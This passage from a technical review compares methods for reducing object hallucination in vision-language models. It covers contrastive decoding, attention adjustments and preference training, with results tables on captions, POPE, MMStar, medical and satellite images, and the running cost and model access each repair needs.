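ACG still removes more than half of the errors in the 12.1% baseline. The F1 score for captions, which combines avoiding absent objects with mentioning real ones, falls from 77.6% to 74.4% at the main setting (γ = 2.4). But at γ = 2.0, F1 rises to 79.0%, and 8.0% of the named objects are not in the image. The captions average 82 words, compared with 92 at γ = 1. This is the best evidence that a contrastive method can improve on greedy decoding without simply leaving out real objects.

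Neither ASCD nor ACG tests its correction against a constant shift or against random noise of the same size. The constant shift is the more urgent control for POPE, because both methods changed how readily the model answered "yes". For captions, replacing the correction at each layer with a random vector of equal length would show whether its direction matters. A method that passed both tests might still be strengthening weak evidence from the image in general. Showing that it removes the language prior would also require comparing errors that persist when the image is removed with errors that disappear.

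## Whether repairs carry over to other models, tasks and errors

Most of the results so far come from LLaVA-1.5 and everyday photographs. A repair could carry over to images not used to tune it, to other models without new settings, or to other abilities and kinds of error. Each needs its own test, because a repair can pass one and fail the others.

How far a repair carries over also depends on whether it changes the model's weights. EAZY searches each new picture for misleading image tokens without changing the weights. The procedure may work on many pictures, but the three tokens it found in the fruit stand picture don't help with a picture of a kitchen, and the model will hallucinate apples again when it runs without EAZY. Training changes the weights, so its effect lasts. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) criticises run-time repairs because they slow the model down without making the model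 itself more faithful to the image.

### The same repair on different models

Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *See Only When Needed* that their method, CAI, transfers reliably across three VLMs. CAI strengthens attention to the image tokens that most resemble the current word's vector, but only in late layers and only when the logit lens shows that the model is uncertain. On LLaVA-1.5, it cut the share of captions that mention an absent object from 56.6% to 39.6%. On InstructBLIP, it cut the share only from 54.2% to 52.8%, so the gain on captions hardly transferred.

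The comparison with other methods also gives CAI an advantage, because Lei and colleagues tuned its settings, partly on POPE questions that also appear in their results, and left the competing methods at their defaults. In their test, PAI lowered LLaVA-1.5's share only to 54.0%, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found that PAI lowered it from 52.8% to 39.1%. The measured effect of a repair can therefore depend heavily on who runs the test.

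Fazli and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They applied six methods to three 7-billion-parameter VLMs, using the settings that each method's developers had released wherever possible. VCD and M3ID are contrastive, AGLA adds a prediction from a masked image, and CAAC adjusts attention to the image tokens. CEI adds a summary of the context to one layer, and AFTER shifts the outputs of 64 attention heads. Each cell gives the share of captions that mention an absent object, followed by the share of real objects mentioned (recall):

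| Decoding | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 33.0% / 64.7% | 46.6% / 79.6% | 50.8% / 75.7% |
| VCD | 42.6% / 69.9% | 53.8% / 80.0% | 59.2% / 74.8% |
| M3ID | 40.8% / 65.2% | 56.2% / 82.2% | 69.8% / 74.0% |
| AGLA | 29.6% / 59.4% | 55.2% / 78.2% | 51.0% / 72.4% |
| CAAC | 30.0% / 64.8% | 38.2% / 74.4% | 38.6% / 72.8% |
| CEI | 30.6% / 64.5% | 31.0% / 68.6% | 30.4% / 69.2% |
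| AFTER | 25.8% / 62.9% | 39.6% / 76.5% | 30.6% / 69.4% |

Methods that made fewer errors usually mentioned fewer real objects. On LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation between the two is 0.73, and on AMBER the equivalent correlation between hallucination rate and Cover is 0.70. Both correlations use only seven points, and the first drops to 0.47 without VCD. But the same calculation gives 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP, so the pattern isn't limited to one model.

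On LLaVA-NeXT, CAAC and CEI reduced the number of captions with errors by only 15 and 12 out of 500, respectively, and left recall almost unchanged. With CEI, the share of named objects that were absent from the image rose slightly, from 9.1% to 9.8%. Both methods lowered recall on the other two models. Fazli and three colleagues developed CAAC, and a similar group developed CEI. CEI uses separate settings for each of the three models, so its results don't show whether it transfers without retuning.

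On AMBER, AFTER lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 31.3% to 30.3% and raised Cover from 48.7% to 51.4%. Improving both is rare, but AFTER selects its attention heads using AMBER data and trains a small network on them.

The settings may explain some of the poor results. Fazli and colleagues ran M3ID with λ = 0.2, ten times the value that worked best for Favero and colleagues. If the code defines λ in the same way, the correction reaches a strength of 6.4 at the 10th token instead of the 100th. AGLA's code also samples by default on some models, which disadvantages it against a greedy baseline. The comparison fairly reflects the results someone would get by downloading these methods, but it is a weaker test of how well they can perform.

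The newest VLMs in the repair experiments described so far are Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, both from 2025, so none of these repairs has been tested on a VLM released in 2026. Newer models don't always benefit less from repairs, though. On MMHal-Bench, the value replacement in *Focus Matters* reduced hallucination in the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B but not in the older LLaVA-1.5-13B.

### Fewer errors or fewer details

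Lasting repairs can also reduce detail along with errors. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) studied four versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other researchers had made with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. All four versions made fewer errors but also mentioned fewer real objects.

Lee asked how much of the improvement the original model could match just by stopping earlier. Lee added a constant b to the logit of the end-of-text token. With greedy decoding, this cuts the original caption at the first point where the raised logit exceeds every other token's, so one run of the model gives the result for every positive b. Lee then chose the b at which the original model's recall fell to that of the trained version, and compared the two models' error rates.

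For the version called RLAIF-V, the share of named objects that were absent fell from 14.4% to 3.4%, a drop of 11 points. The original model, stopped early enough to have the same recall, had a rate of about 7.7%. Early stopping therefore reproduces 61% of the drop, and about 4.3 points remain. The last column gives this percentage for two separate sets of 500 COCO images:

| Version | Named objects that were absent | Real objects mentioned | Kinds of object per caption | Words | Drop reproduced by stopping early |
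| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 | |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 | 61%, 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 | 77%, 61% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 | 86%, 74% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 | too uncertain |

Many studies report caption length as a safeguard, but it doesn't detect this loss. RLAIF-V writes slightly more words than the original model but names one fewer kind of object per caption. When Lee matched the captions by length instead of recall, early stopping reproduced at most 24% of the improvement. The same loss could go unnoticed in studies of other repairs that report only caption length.

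However, the trained versions don't lose these objects by stopping too soon. When Lee lowered the logit of the end token to make them write more, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2% to 9% of the recall they had lost on COCO, and at least 94% of the object mentions they added were repeats of objects already in the caption. The original model's caption of the same image named about half of the objects that the trained versions had missed.

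Lee therefore tried adding objects back to the captions. For each object that only the original model had named with enough confidence, the method appended a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." On the second set of images, this brought the recall of these three versions to within one point of the original model's. Counting each kind of object once per caption, 21.6% of the objects in RLAIF-V's extended captions weren't in the image, compared with 26.9% for the original model. The other two versions were only one or two points better than the original. More than half of the appended objects weren't in the image, so the method needs a way to check them.

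### Perception, reasoning and mathematics

Fazli and colleagues also ran the six methods on MMStar, which tests general ability. No method raised the average score on more than one of the three models. The clearest pattern was in fine-grained perception, where 14 of the 18 combinations of method and model lost accuracy and the average change across all 18 was a loss of 1.5 points. The only combinations that gained more than one point were M3ID on LLaVA-1.5 (4.4 points) and CEI on LLaVA-NeXT (1.2).

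Each MMStar category has only 250 questions, so a single change of two or three points means little. So many of the 18 changes went the same way, however, that together they are better evidence of harm, although the methods share three baselines.

The largest changes are poor evidence that AGLA improved or damaged LLaVA-1.5's reasoning. The questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%. AGLA raised the mathematics score from 19.6% to 26.0%, which is about chance, and lowered the science and technology score from 25.2% to 14.8%. A score so far below chance suggests a problem with the format of the answers or a habit of picking certain letters.

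Lee found no significant change in MMStar accuracy for any of the four preference-trained models. On POPE, RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the original model. Shifting the original model's yes-or-no margin until the model answered "yes" as often as RLAIF-V brought its accuracy to within 0.8 points of RLAIF-V's.

### Medical images

In medicine, a VLM may mistake the leads of a heart monitor on a chest X-ray for a catheter, because reports mention catheters more often. *Anatomical Region-Guided Contrastive Decoding*, by Liang, Liu and colleagues, describes ARCD, a contrastive method for such images. For every image, ARCD also needs a box around the relevant anatomical region or an outline of it, supplied by an expert or a segmentation model.

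ARCD runs the VLM twice. In one run, it triples the attention weights on the region's image tokens and rescales all the weights. In the other, it multiplies the vectors of those tokens by 0.01, which nearly deletes them. It then combines the two predictions as

γ·log p(guided) + (1 − γ)·log p(unguided),

with γ at about 1.3 to 1.5. This is the usual contrastive formula with a = γ − 1, so the correction is weaker than VCD's. The damaged input lacks the relevant region but keeps the rest of the image.

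Liang and colleagues tested ARCD on Phi-3.5-Vision, a model with 4.2 billion parameters, after general medical training and again after further training on each dataset. The baseline is greedy decoding:

| Images | Further training | Unmodified | VCD | ARCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | No | 47.2% | 48.4% | 50.8% |
| | Yes | 69.3% | 69.7% | 78.0% |
| CT, X-ray and MRI (SLAKE) | No | 50.0% | 50.8% | 55.1% |
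| | Yes | 82.3% | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| Eye ultrasound (OBScan) | No | 61.8% | 63.0% | 65.7% |
| | Yes | 89.8% | 89.8% | 92.1% |

ARCD did better than VCD in every row. The percentages are consistent with 254 test questions per dataset, so its gains would be 2 to 22 more correct answers. For models that were not trained further, the reported scores match the best results from the search for settings, and the best attention multiplier differed between datasets. A new type of scan may therefore need new settings.

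The outline also gives ARCD information that the unmodified model and VCD don't have. If a question is about tubes in one part of the lung, a box around that part helps answer it. Simply drawing a box on the image also gave a steady improvement. Running ARCD with an outline around the wrong region would show how much of the gain depends on correct guidance. Further training added 22 to 32 points, far more than any decoding method, so much of the original model's difficulty was probably a lack of medical knowledge.

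### Satellite and aerial images

*RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds misreading the image as a whole, a kind of error that rarely comes up with everyday photographs. For example, a model may take a greyscale satellite image for a colour one and then mistake its fields for buildings. The benchmark has 2,023 questions about the type of image, the scene, and the objects, including their attributes and relations.

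The decoding repair needs no image annotations, but its developers set its strength separately for each model. It applies the logit lens to layers 29 to 31, selects those with more attention to the image relative to the question than the last layer has, and mixes their logits into the final ones.

With greedy decoding, the share of answers without a hallucination rose from 49.7% to 50.4% for LLaVA-1.5, and from 40.5% to 43.1% for GeoChat and 61.0% to 62.5% for VHM, two VLMs trained on remote-sensing images. Although LLaVA-1.5 improved slightly overall, its share on questions about the type of image fell from 31.3% to 20.1%. A repair for objects can therefore make another kind of error more common.

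Zhou and colleagues got better results by warning the models in the prompt that the question might mention objects or attributes that weren't in the image. This raised the share from 50.1% to 57.0% for LLaVA-1.5, from 70.4% to 74.6% for Qwen2-VL and from 60.6% to 65.7% for VHM. Also asking LLaVA-1.5 to describe the image first raised its share to 60.9%, a total gain of 10.8 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives the gain as 21.63 percentage points, which is actually the relative increase. The benchmark includes deliberately misleading questions, so the warning may help less elsewhere.

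Training Qwen2-VL on 30,000 questions and answers, half of them misleading, raised its score from 70.4% to 77.3%. Qwen-VL-Max, a larger model, wrote the training answers and judged the results, so some of the gain could come from imitating a style of answer that the judge rates highly.

### Training a model to depend on the evidence

Training could also teach a model to rely on the right region. VISOR's adapters are a narrow example, since each one covers a single word for a material. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *DeFacto*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this for questions in general, using about 100,000 images in three versions:

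- The original image, for which the model should mark the relevant regions and answer correctly.
- The image with the relevant regions masked, for which it should answer "unknown".
- The image with irrelevant regions masked, for which it should still give the correct answer.

The last version stops the model from learning to answer "unknown" whenever it sees a mask.

The model wrote four responses to each question, and the training favoured those with a higher reward than the group's average. When the evidence was masked, a guess lost points, and a correct guess lost more because the model couldn't have got the answer from the image.

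To choose DeFacto's regions, another copy of Qwen2.5-VL lists the things the question refers to, and an object detector finds them. This process doesn't use attribution, so DeFacto teaches the model to use the evidence it should have used without first finding out what caused its errors. Training on regions from EAGLE would be closer to a lasting repair based on attribution.

DeFacto improved on the original model on all 15 question-answering benchmarks in the main comparison. Its training data includes VQAv2, ChartQA and DocVQA, so the results on these are not tests on a new dataset. Spatial relations (VSR) are a better test if they weren't also among the training sources, and accuracy there rose from 63.6% to 71.0%. The stages of training show that the improvement wasn't steady:

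| Training | Outside knowledge (OKVQA) | Spatial relations (VSR) | Documents (DocVQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.9% | 63.6% | 92.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.0% | 54.5% | 51.9% |
| Masked images added | 55.7% | 53.7% | 84.3% |
| Rewards for answer and format | 56.9% | 58.4% | 85.4% |
| All rewards | 61.7% | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model much worse, so the large gains from adding masked images mostly made up for that drop. Only the full method beat the original model. Its last step added both the special rewards for masked images and a reward for marking the right region, so the table doesn't show the effect of each one alone.

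When Xu and colleagues masked the regions that people had marked as evidence, DeFacto declined to answer 64.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% for GRIT, another model trained to point at regions. DeFacto still answered more than a third of the questions without the evidence. It scored 88.6% on POPE, but Xu and colleagues didn't compare it with the original model or test it on captions, so it's unclear how much this training reduces object hallucination.

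*Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) uses visual cues to build pairs of answers for preference training, each with one answer that fits the image and one that contains a hallucination. This training improved LLaVA-1.5-7B by 31.3% on MMVP, 6.0% on MMStar and 4.0% on CV-Bench, another test of visual ability. A lasting repair can therefore improve other abilities too, which the run-time methods that Fazli and colleagues compared rarely did.

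### Access and running cost

Many of these repairs are impossible on a closed model, because the companies that sell access generally return text and, at most, the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Huang sorts methods by whether they need only the model's text, its logits or its internal states.

That is enough to add a warning to the prompt, and it may also be enough for contrastive decoding on yes-or-no questions. The difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" equals the difference between their logits, so one request with the photograph and one with a grey square would give both of VISOR's margins. For a caption, the user would need a pair of requests for every token and a way to make the model continue a given text.

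EAGLE doesn't need internal states either, but it needs the probability the model assigns to a fixed text. To rank 64 regions, it also has to run the model on 4,160 partly hidden images. Methods that change attention, hidden states or image tokens need the model's weights and code. Training needs them too, unless the company that provides the model offers training as a service.

The table combines the access each repair needs with its running time relative to ordinary decoding. The times come from different studies and models, so small differences mean little. AUE is a competing method in the tests of *Focus Matters*, which ran on Qwen2.5-VL:

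| Repair | Access | Relative time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAI, attention change only | Internal states | 1.03 |
| *Focus Matters* | Internal states | 1.04 |
| ACG | Internal states | 1.19 |
| PAI | Internal states and logits | 1.38 |
| CAI with contrastive decoding | Internal states and logits | 1.47 |
| VCD | Logits | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| GACD | Gradients and logits | about 2 |
| CRG | Gradients and internal states | 2.27 |
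| AUE | Internal states | 12.9 |

PAI is probably faster than VCD because its second run leaves out the image tokens. The fastest repairs only change attention or values during the normal run. In Lei and colleagues' test, CAI's attention change alone lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 56.6% to 43.6%, so CAI got most of its benefit on captions with almost no added running time.

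Running time does not include preparation. Of the 44 core studies in Huang's review, which mostly concern text-only models, 12 trained nothing but still needed example data to calibrate a method. ARCD needs an outline for every image. DeFacto used eight H100 GPUs for training. It needs no second run afterwards, but it writes out regions and reasoning before each answer, which takes longer than answering directly.
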